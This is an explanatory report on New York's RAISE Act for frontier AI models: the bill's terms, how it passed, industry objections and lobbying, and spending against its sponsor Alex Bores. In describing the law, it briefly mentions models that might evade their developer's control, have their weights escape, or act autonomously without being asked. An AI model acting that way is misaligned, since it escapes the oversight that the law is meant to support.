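# Industry opposition to New York's RAISE Act and the super PAC campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores

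## What did the RAISE Act require, and how does New York finish a bill after it passes?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The state legislature passed it in June 2025 over the technology industry's opposition, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature largely rewrite it. By then Leading the Future, a political spending network, had chosen the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, as its first target. The network's funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and the network spent millions of dollars against him. On 23 June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had co-sponsored the bill.

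### The text that passed in June 2025

The bill added a single article to New York's general business law. The AI Safety Newsletter's *The RAISE Act* summarized it as four "guardrails": a public safety plan, a ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable risks, a duty to report serious incidents, and fines for companies that broke the rules. How much these required of a company depends on the bill's definitions, which take up more than half of its five printed pages (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

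The duties applied only to a "large developer", a company or other private body that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers had to calculate that cost from the average published price of cloud computing in the United States, regardless of what they had paid. A smaller model also counted as a frontier model if a developer trained it to similar ability using a frontier model or its outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation, and spent more than $5 million on computing to do so. A company that had only distilled one cheap model was still not covered by the bill, because it would not have spent the $100 million.

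In practice, the bill covered few companies. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that a test based on spending would also cover companies with no revenue, probably including Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. Universities were exempt when doing academic research. Start-ups that built products on another company's model had no obligations under the bill because they had not trained a frontier model themselves. Big developers could not avoid the bill by locating elsewhere, since it applied to any frontier model that a company developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York.

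Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and publish a "safety and security protocol". This document had to describe:

- protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm;
- cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers;
- the testing procedure, in detail, including how the company checked whether the model could evade its developer's control or help create another frontier model;
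- the senior staff responsible for compliance.

The company could redact trade secrets and other sensitive information from the public copy of its protocol. The state attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could request a fuller copy, with redactions only where federal law justified them. The company also had to review the protocol every year and keep records of its tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for five years after it stopped deploying the model. Deployment included a company's own use of its model as well as release to customers, but not training or evaluation.

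All of this is disclosure and record-keeping, and MultiState and Transformer both described the RAISE Act as primarily a transparency bill. But one clause also barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The wording did not limit this ban to cases where the developer's own assessment found such a risk, although MultiState and Transformer each presented it that way. The attorney general could therefore, in principle, have sued a company that had tested its model and sincerely judged it safe. The bill also did not define "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", a difficulty he considered common to many laws. Hochul's rewrite removed the release ban.

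The bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm also had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If a person did the damage, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

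The bill was narrower than some of the first reports suggested. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) reported on the night of the vote that developers would be liable for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. But the bill covered a cyberattack only if an AI model carried it out essentially on its own. An attack by a criminal who used a chatbot to help write malicious code would not have qualified, however large the losses. Developers who broke the bill's rules would be liable to the state. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it didn't change their rights under other laws.

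Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the attorney general and the homeland security division, starting when they learned of it or had enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. Actual critical harm counted as a safety incident. Four other kinds of events counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm: the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the failure of a critical safety control, unauthorized use, and a model acting autonomously in ways no user had asked for.

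Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, either by suing for a civil penalty or by asking a court to order the company to comply. The penalty depended on the severity of the violation, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The final law sets much lower maximums.

The bill that passed in June 2025 was already a compromise of sorts. A version that the New York State Senate published on 3 June would have required every large developer to hire an outside auditor once a year and publish the auditor's report. It would also have protected employees who warned the company or the attorney general of serious risks, and required a company to write a safety protocol before training its first qualifying model. The sponsors' revised version of 9 June had none of these provisions. It also changed the test for crimes by an AI model from "limited" human intervention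 to "no meaningful" human intervention, and made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what other people did with its model. After the vote, WRVO (2025), a public radio station in upstate New York, still reported on 16 June that developers would be subject to third-party review. Comparisons of the final law with "the original bill" can be ambiguous, because the legislature never passed the version with audits.

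### The sponsors and the vote

Bores has represented part of Manhattan's Upper East Side in the Assembly since January 2023. Unusually for a state legislator who writes technology bills, he came from the technology industry. He studied industrial relations and economics at Cornell, then earned a master's in computer science at Georgia Tech, specializing in machine learning. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, the data analysis company, starting as a data scientist and later leading work for the US government. He then worked at start-ups, one of which used AI models to help banks catch money laundering. Attack advertisements later used his years at Palantir against him. The Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, is a Brooklyn Democrat who had already challenged large technology companies with a law to protect children on social media.

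Bores told Transformer that he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said they were skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public documents describing the risks. He blamed incentives more than bad faith. In his view, a company that has to meet quarterly profit targets or raise money is under pressure to cut corners on its own safety plan, and a legal minimum that binds every competitor gives it a reason not to. By his account, he sent the affected companies an early draft in the autumn of 2024 and another that December, before introducing the bill in March 2025.

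In a statement on the day of the vote, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2025), Gounardes compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. According to the statement's background notes, many large AI companies had promised to write safety plans but no law required them to, and OpenAI had found that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat.

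Open States' *S 6953* (2025) shows the bill leaving committee and passing both chambers on a single day, 12 June 2025. The Senate voted first, and PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* gives the count as 58 to 1, which required votes from both parties. The Assembly then passed the Senate's bill in place of its own identical one. Bores's version had 17 co-sponsors in the Assembly. The first name after his in the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* is that of Lasher, who would be his main rival for the congressional seat a year later.

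### From passage to law

After both chambers of the New York legislature pass a bill, legislators negotiate it again with the governor. The state constitution gives the governor ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, or thirty days if the bill arrives when the legislature is out of session. But that period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, and the constitution sets no deadline for delivery.

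When the Assembly passes a bill first, legislative rules require its delivery to the governor within a set period of up to 45 days, according to a June 2025 explanation by MultiState. When the Senate goes first, as it did with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can ask for the bill to be held, and by long-standing custom the legislature waits until the governor calls for it. Governors usually call for bills in batches and can leave the contentious ones until the end of the year. Hochul did this with a ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. The legislature passed the ban in June 2023, and she called for it and vetoed it on 22 December.

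Once she has a bill, the governor can sign it or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Between those two choices lies the chapter amendment. The name comes from the numbered "chapter" that each new law becomes in the state's annual volume of laws. It works like this:

1. Before acting on the bill, the governor tells its sponsors and the legislative leaders what changes she wants. They may be technical corrections, or they may gut the bill.
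2. The two sides bargain. The governor can threaten a veto, and the sponsors have to decide how weak a law they would still prefer to no law.
3. If they agree, the governor signs the bill exactly as the legislature passed it.
4. The legislative leaders introduce another bill that makes the agreed changes, usually when the new session opens in January, and both chambers pass it.

No law requires the legislature to take the last step, but MultiState noted that no legislature had yet gone back on such a deal. Legislative leaders have reason to keep their word, since they will want the governor's signature on hundreds of other bills. Hochul had used the device more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her. A request for changes to the RAISE Act was therefore routine, but the changes were unusually extensive. The amending bill, as the New York State Senate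 published it, repeals the whole article that Hochul had signed and replaces it with a new one.

The legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Governor Hochul on 9 December 2025, 180 days after passing it. Under a ten-day deadline, she had until 20 December to act, and she signed it on the 19th.

Those six months gave the bill's opponents a second chance. They had lost the Senate by 57 votes, but now they had to persuade only the governor, and they could succeed without a veto if she asked for changes. MultiState predicted a lobbying effort like the one in California over SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By October, people close to the negotiations were telling Transformer that a veto was unlikely, but they worried that industry pressure would weaken the bill.

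### Federal law and federal elections

Under the US Constitution, Congress can preempt a state law even after it is signed, either by passing a valid federal law that conflicts with it or by barring states from regulating the subject at all. When the RAISE Act passed, federal lawmakers were considering a ten-year ban on state restrictions on AI, Bloomberg Law reported that night. Bores told Transformer that the best version of his bill would be a federal one, but that "the optimal version is one that exists."

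Bores's run for Congress brought the dispute under federal election law. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies and unions, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Its payments for ads urging voters to elect or defeat a particular candidate are called independent expenditures, and it must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). It must also name its donors, though a donor may be a nonprofit that does not have to name its own.

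## What did the bill's opponents say was wrong with it?

Trade associations and investors made most of the public case against the RAISE Act, while the companies it would have covered said little under their own names. The sponsors kept revising the bill during the several months in 2025 when opponents were writing about it, so some of the complaints concern clauses that the sponsors removed before the legislature voted.

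### Who wanted a veto, and who wanted changes?

On 12 May, eight organizations and one policy analyst told the legislature's leaders that they opposed the bill outright. Their joint letter, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was signed by three technology trade associations (NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA), along with software groups and free-market think tanks. A fourth trade association, the Consumer Technology Association, followed on 9 June with its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025).

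About thirty New York investors, including Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures, praised the bill's aim but asked legislators to reconsider its outside audits and liability provisions. Their letter of 29 May appeared in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). The sponsors dropped the audits within two weeks.

In its first memo, the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, also urged lawmakers to "revise" the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). After the vote, the group used its web page *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* to tell readers to ask Hochul for a veto.

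NetChoice and CCIA called for a veto on 17 June, as did Chamber of Progress, which said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. A day later, Tech:NYC (2025), which speaks for the city's technology industry, said the bill "misses the mark" and would burden smaller companies, but it offered to keep working with policymakers and did not ask for a veto. By December the main request had changed to major amendments, with AI companies and start-ups pressing to bring the bill closer to SB 53, California's new frontier AI law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

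### Vague terms

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger (2025), objected to the bill's requirements that developers prevent "unreasonable risk", predict "reasonably foreseeable" misuse and describe "reasonable protections". Hedger argued that the technology has almost unlimited uses, so no company could know in advance what it had to do to comply. The American Innovators Network, in *Stop the RAISE Act*, said the definition of "critical harm" was also vague.

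The complaint about "critical harm" is weak because the bill set numerical minimums for it and limited how the harm could come about. NetChoice also misread "reasonably foreseeable". The phrase appears once in the June 2025 text, in the passage that limits a developer's responsibility for what others do with its model.

Opponents had a stronger case against the term "unreasonable risk." The bill banned the release of models that posed such a risk and required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" against it, but did not specify how much safeguarding was enough. A company could have published a complete safety protocol and still not known whether it had complied. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, replied that "unreasonable risk" is a familiar standard in other areas of law and that precise technical rules would go out of date quickly. But courts define such standards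 case by case, and frontier developers had no cases to go by. Encode also understated the bill's requirements when it wrote that developers would only have to report on how they test for severe risks.

### Blame for other people's misuse

Hedger wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company liable when a criminal types a fraudulent letter. CCIA (2025) also objected to holding developers liable for users' misconduct, and added that the bill would take away the legal protections developers use to manage this risk.

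CCIA's addition fits the March text, which the New York State Senate also published. That version voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability for violations onto its users. The text that passed in June had no such clause, and CCIA issued its statement five days after the vote. The June text also made it harder to blame a developer for harm done by someone else. In March it was enough that the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to do the harm. By June the harm had to be foreseeable and preventable, and the developer could argue that someone else was responsible. This is closer to blaming a carmaker for leaving out a safety feature it could easily have fitted than to blaming it for a customer's speeding.

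Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill's whole approach. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, told Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone, as they mostly do with software. Labenz replied that some harms, such as a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, are so large that punishment comes too late. Perault answered that even after COVID-19 governments had not shut down research on dangerous viruses, because the same research may help to stop them.

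Perault also doubted that safety plans work. Publishing one might prevent very few incidents, in which case the law would slow developers down for little gain. Labenz agreed that such plans are not a strong barrier but thought they would at least keep the public from "flying blind" about what companies were building. Encode argued that the state should both prosecute anyone who makes a bioweapon with AI and require developers to test for that danger beforehand. Much of this dispute depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is and whether a written plan changes what a company does. Neither Perault nor Labenz offered evidence on the second point.

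### Start-ups and the $100 million threshold

The sponsors usually answered worries about start-ups by saying that the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The American Innovators Network called this a myth. It said the $100 million included all of a company's research over its entire life, so "every startup will eventually be covered." Perault made a similar argument about a company that builds many models at $25 million each.

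The text that the New York State Senate published does not support this. "Compute cost" covered only the computing used in a model's final training run, not earlier experiments or salaries. Only spending on frontier models counted toward a company's total, and a $25 million model trained from scratch did not qualify as a frontier model, so a start-up could have trained any number of such models without becoming a "large developer".

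The argument does work for distilled models, because they had a lower threshold of $5 million and the bill set no time limit on adding up the costs. The bill would have applied to a start-up that spent $125 million distilling five models from a frontier model at $25 million each. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, went further on its campaign page and said the bill would regulate any developer that spent more than $5 million on a distilled model. That is wrong, because the developer also had to pass the $100 million total.

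The American Innovators Network also predicted that more organizations would reach the threshold as training became more efficient. But because the threshold is in dollars, greater efficiency would mean that fewer organizations reach it, unless companies spend the savings on bigger models. Zeff (2025), in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, wrote that $100 million was seemingly more than any model available in June 2025 had cost to train, although MultiState had named five companies that the bill would probably cover.

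A higher threshold would not have met Perault's deeper objection. The sponsors offered the small number of covered companies as a reassurance, but Perault called it "the thing we fear most". In his view, a law written for five or ten companies accepts a concentrated market and helps keep it concentrated. Andreessen Horowitz wants a founder with a few engineers to be able to build at the frontier, and it also makes its money by investing in such founders. Labenz thought the cost of computing had already limited the frontier to a handful of companies, regardless of the law.

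Perault preferred a threshold based on annual revenue, because revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply. California adopted a version of this idea in SB 53, most of which applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold would have exempted a company that spent heavily on computing but had no product to sell yet.

### Open models

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the models. In a letter of 10 June, the AI Alliance (2025) warned that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It argued that developers cannot prevent misuse of an open model because the people who download it control how it is used. Under such a ban, start-ups that build on free models would have to pay for closed models or use older ones.

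Encode replied that nothing in the bill was incompatible with open models. It correctly noted that the cybersecurity duties covered only models within the developer's control and that the bill had no special rules for modified copies. But the bill treated making a model available for "modification" as deployment, and it required the developer to test whether modification could increase the risk of critical harm. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests or withdraw the model if a problem emerges, but the developer of an open model can do neither once the weights are public. The ban on unreasonable risk would therefore have restricted open models more than closed ones. That would have given a large developer some reason to hesitate before releasing an open model, but it falls far short of a ban on open models. The investors' fear for "individual developers and smaller teams"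 has even less support in the text, since such teams would not have been large developers.

The AI Alliance also said that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because efficient small models were already competing with the largest ones. This criticism is fair, since the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that someone trained cheaply from scratch. But it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the bill covered too many developers, because the obvious remedy would be a broader law.

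### Other states, Congress and the First Amendment

NetChoice argued that AI crosses state borders by nature and that a "patchwork" of state laws would be a nightmare to comply with. The joint letter of May had gone further, saying that New York would become the "de facto national regulator" of developers with no direct business ties to the state. The March text did lack a territorial limit, but before the vote the sponsors restricted the bill to models with some connection to New York.

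In June the patchwork of state laws was still mostly a prediction. Zeff described the bill as the first that would legally require transparency from frontier developers anywhere in the United States. The patchwork became more concrete in September, when California enacted SB 53. New York's bill was stricter, requiring safety protocols to be more detailed and to meet the "appropriately reduce" standard. A company could probably have satisfied both states by following the stricter rule each time, but it would have had to work with two sets of definitions. Opponents of the RAISE Act could now recommend California's milder law instead.

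The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better but doubted that one was coming. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag these days." Encode pointed out that Congress had passed almost no major technology regulation in more than twenty years.

NetChoice's last objection was that the bill might violate the First Amendment. Hedger wrote that requiring a company to describe how it would reduce the risk of critical harm compels it to speak. Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court was skeptical of a California law that made businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites. Perault likewise thought courts would more readily accept required disclosure of plain facts, such as the date a model's training data ends, than required forecasts of risk. The *Bonta* decision does not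 bind courts in New York, and the bill required some factual records as well as judgments about risk. But Encode's long list of rebuttals did not address this objection.

### Evidence of need, and the charge of haste

The joint letter called the bill premature and said its supporters had not shown that the benefits would exceed the cost of compliance and lost innovation. Chamber of Progress later told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today", Transformer reported. The joint letter also asked why, if frontier models are so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, the state's university research project. The bill did not name Empire AI, but it exempted academic research at universities.

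Supporters relied on expert warnings. In material published by the New York State Senate, the sponsors cited the International AI Safety Report on the danger of AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. A report commissioned by California's governor, released days after the New York vote, found growing evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This evidence concerned the models' growing abilities, and nobody on either side pointed to a catastrophe that had already happened. Encode asked whether opponents wanted to wait for one.

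The American Innovators Network said the bill would duplicate what many developers already did. That claim weakens the group's warning about crushing costs, at least for those developers, but it also means the sponsors have to explain what the law would add. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Bores said the law would make some of the companies' voluntary commitments binding, including those from an international summit in Seoul in 2024, though it would require less than they had promised.

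CCIA and Chamber of Progress complained that the bill was rushed. Transformer disagreed, noting that it had first covered the bill in January. But the sponsors published the final wording only three days before the vote. The Consumer Technology Association's memo, dated the day the new wording came out, still addressed the previous version. Opponents had little time to study the last changes, although most were concessions to them.

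### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic had no official position when the bill passed, but its co-founder Jack Clark posted several concerns on X on 13 June. He thought key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that companies might get no chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state took action. He said a loose definition of "safety incident" and a 72-hour reporting deadline could produce so many reports that they distracted from serious problems. He also warned that multimillion-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations" would be "a real risk to smaller companies". Clark said state bills should focus narrowly on transparency and that a single national rule would be ideal.

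Bores called parts of this misleading. He replied that financial companies in New York already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He also argued that a guaranteed chance to fix problems before any penalty would leave the law nearly toothless. Gounardes told Zeff that Clark's criticism "misses the mark" because the bill did not apply to small companies.

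The bill's text supports some of each side's case. The first report of an incident needed only a date, the reason it qualified and a short description. Fines had to reflect the severity of the violation, but the bill set no lower limit for minor ones and gave companies no right to correct a mistake before being fined. Clark's criticism of the definition of a safety incident was stronger. The category for autonomous behavior could cover ordinary events with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The bill also did not specify how large an increase in risk made such an event reportable, so a cautious company might well have reported too much.

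OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when Zeff asked them about the bill. IAPP listed Meta, along with IBM and Oracle, as a member of the AI Alliance, which opposed the bill, but membership is weaker evidence of Meta's position than a statement from the company would be. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law that Hochul eventually signed.

### The supporters and the 84% poll

The bill's best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI. Labor groups, some start-ups and some investors also backed it. In an op-ed, Bores (2025) and a co-author compared the bill to building codes, which "don't stop construction" but make sure buildings are safe. Zeff reported that Bores also rejected the warning that developers would keep their best models out of New York. Bores saw "no economic reasons" for companies to give up the third-largest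 state economy in the US over fairly light rules.

Parents joined the campaign late. In a letter of 12 December that Tech Oversight (2025) published, some who had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. The American Innovators Network had said the bill would do little for children's safety. That criticism had some basis in the bill's text, because a chatbot's harm to one child would have fallen far short of the definition of critical harm.

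Supporters often cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill and 8% opposed it. The pollster, Matthew Shelter, reported in *NEW POLL* (2025) that Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Support was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the bill.

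Shelter's article ran as sponsored content three days before the vote, and it did not name a client for the poll or give the wording of the questions. It described the bill as requiring companies to test for catastrophes such as disruption of the power grid. If respondents heard a similar summary without the objections, high support is unsurprising. They also answered before the sponsors removed the audits from the bill. The breakdown by race is odd. Support was 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters, which is consistent with a total of 84% only if Hispanic voters made up more than half of the sample or support was much lower among voters outside these three groups.

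Even *RTFB*, a supporter's detailed reading of the bill, conceded that the issue had "very low salience" for the public. The poll is reasonable evidence that many New Yorkers liked the idea of safety rules for advanced AI when someone described it to them, but much weaker evidence about whether they would base their votes on it.

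## How did opponents lobby and advertise against the bill in 2025?

AI companies could comment on the RAISE Act about seven months before the public could read it. Bores told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that he sent out the first of two drafts in August 2024 and published the bill in March 2025. He said he received proposed edits to both drafts and more after he published the bill.

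Both sides drew lessons from SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed a month after Bores sent out his first draft. Bores told Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, that he had studied the criticism of the California bill, thought parts of it were in good faith, and made "a lot of changes" as a result. *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure*, written before the 2025 session by Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, blamed the veto on the bill's provisions and "a poor process." The association said it would aim to support rules that protected consumers and still let the industry grow.

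Bores told Transformer that some groups gave "very substantive engagement" during the drafting, while others, mainly "venture capital groups in California", sent no feedback and later became some of the loudest groups spending money to kill the bill. This is only his side of the story, since the American Innovators Network did not answer Transformer's questions.

### Concessions before the vote

The sponsors made most of their concessions in the nine days before the bill passed. The table compares the three versions that the New York State Senate published.

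| Provision | 5 March | 3 June | 9 June (passed 12 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for employees who report serious risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety protocol before training a first qualifying model | Yes, published | Yes, sent to the state only | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
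| Joint liability for affiliated companies set up to avoid penalties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limited to models with a link to New York | No | Yes | Yes |

The change to the fines mattered most to the biggest companies. The March text set the maximum fines as percentages of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, while the June texts set fixed sums. The two methods give the same maximums for a developer that had spent $200 million. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. For one that had barely passed the $100 million threshold, it doubled from $5 million to $10 million.

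A few changes went against the companies. On 3 June the sponsors removed an exemption that applied when the bill's requirements conflicted with a federal contract. They also added a requirement to test whether a model could evade its developer's control.

The audit requirement was removed from the bill between 3 and 9 June. Bores attributed this to negotiations with the industry, which he said had refused to accept audits, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores, sponsor of New York’s AI*. The best-documented request for the change is the New York investors' letter of 29 May. It is less clear which AI companies pressed for it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) also blamed heavy industry influence, but it wrongly said that New York had "initially passed" an audit requirement. Neither chamber voted on a version that contained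 one.

In November, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had lobbied "unsuccessfully" before the bill passed. It did pass, but by then the industry had got rid of the bill's only outside check on whether companies followed their own safety plans.

### From the legislature to the governor

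The American Innovators Network started its public campaign while the legislature was still considering the RAISE Act. It told City & State that it planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. The money was also for opposing a broader AI bill by state Senator Kristen Gonzalez and a bill by Bores and Gounardes on disclosing the data used to train AI models.

In a memo to lawmakers, the group warned that, at worst, the bills might get teachers and people who help victims of domestic violence into legal trouble for using AI, and might subject students to rules meant for companies like OpenAI. None of this could have happened under the RAISE Act, which covered only the largest developers. By criticizing several bills together, the group could make fears about one bill seem to apply to another.

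The sponsors criticized the industry in turn. Gounardes said the people investing the most in AI had also "bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign". Bores said he would not take technology advice from Andreessen Horowitz because it had hired Daniel Penny, whom a jury had acquitted over the death of Jordan Neely on the New York subway. Gonzalez asked why the industry objected to regulation when leaders such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for it. She said she had not yet seen a bill that the industry was "truly willing to support in a substantive way".

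After the bill passed, the lobbyists turned to Hochul, and three trade associations called for a veto within a week. Around the same time, Bores claimed that representatives of Andreessen Horowitz were phoning New York's members of Congress to get them to speak out against the bill. Transformer reported his claim but did not cite confirmation from any member.

Members of Congress had no vote on the bill, but calling them would have made sense. A public objection from a New York Democrat could have made it politically easier for Hochul to veto the bill. Congress was also considering its own ban on state AI rules, so opponents could use their arguments against the RAISE Act in Washington as well as in Albany.

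By August, the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, were backing a push for a veto. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) called it a "lobbying blitz." Hochul had not said publicly whether she would sign the bill.

### The American Innovators Network's contracts and advertisements

The American Innovators Network's lobbying is the best documented of any opponent's. In October, Transformer reported that state disclosure records showed the group had contracts worth more than $250,000 with firms hired to lobby in Albany and across the state that year.

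One of these contracts, with the lobbying firm J Strategies, went beyond meetings with officials. The firm planned to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and mobilizing the public through social media, online petitions and community outreach. The group was paying the firm to find and organize citizens who would then contact the government. This is legal and common, but it makes it harder for officials to tell how much opposition would have existed without the money.

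The group also advertised directly to voters. Transformer found the following in the companies' records of political ads:

| Platform | Period in 2025 | Spending | Times shown | Cost per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Late June to early October | Almost $60,000 | More than 6 million | Just under $10 |
| Facebook | Start of June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | About 2 million | About $29 to $35 |

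The cost per thousand views comes from dividing the spending by the number of times the ads appeared. The Google ads targeted the RAISE Act, but the Facebook total also covers ads about other New York bills. Some of the Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. That may partly explain the higher price, because advertisers generally pay more to reach people likely to respond than to reach as many people as possible. The group also advertised on X, warning that overregulation could "wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs", but X does not publish what political advertisers spend.

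The Google and Facebook campaigns drew about eight million views, but a view is one appearance of an ad on a screen, and online campaigns usually show the same ad to the same person many times. If each person saw the ads ten times, the campaigns reached about 800,000 people in a state of roughly 20 million. At $117,000 to $130,000, they were a cheap way to tell part of the public that the bill existed and might lead to job losses. The same money would not have paid for a sustained television campaign in New York City, and it was probably too little to change opinion across the state.

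Advertising on this scale may still have helped in a negotiation with one governor. If one in every thousand Facebook views had led someone to send the form letter, Hochul's office would have received 2,000 letters, at a cost of about $30 each. Transformer did not report how many people sent one. Receiving many letters can make an issue look contentious even when few voters have heard of it, although an experienced governor's staff would recognize a form letter.

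Transformer estimated that the group spent "at least $300,000" against AI regulation in New York in the year up to October. Adding the lobbying contracts and the digital ads gives more than $350,000, but the lower figure may be safer because some of the lobbying contracts could have paid for online campaigning, which would then be counted twice. Both figures include spending on more than the RAISE Act.

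### Alphabet and Meta

The large technology companies' actions are less clear. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta had "concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act", according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The December article described a broader increase in state lobbying by big technology companies since 2023 and said they were also preparing for the legislative session beginning in January.

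This shows that both companies cared about the bill, but not how much they spent on it. New York requires lobbyists and their clients to report their total spending and list the bills they worked on, but not to divide the total among those bills. A company that listed fifteen bills could have spent almost its whole budget on the RAISE Act or almost none of it. Adding up the totals of every company that listed the bill would greatly exaggerate the cost of the campaign against it.

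The filings also do not show that a company wanted a veto, because a company can report lobbying on a bill when it wants only a new definition or a longer deadline.

### The AI Alliance and its universities

The AI Alliance began running ads on Meta's platforms on 23 November, about two weeks before the legislature delivered the bill to Hochul. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, used Meta's public ad library to estimate that the group spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on them in a month. The ads may have reached more than two million people.

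The ads, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", said the bill would slow down a technology industry that supported 400,000 high-tech jobs. The AI Alliance's *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses* describes that figure as a state count of all high-tech employment and puts AI or AI-related jobs in New York City at just over 40,000. Neither figure is an estimate of how many jobs the bill would have eliminated.

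The campaign was unusual because the AI Alliance's members included universities as well as companies such as Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle. Field found that the academic members included New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Notre Dame, Louisiana State University, and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. Bores earned his first degree at Cornell. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the ads. Only Northeastern replied, and it did not comment before the article came out.

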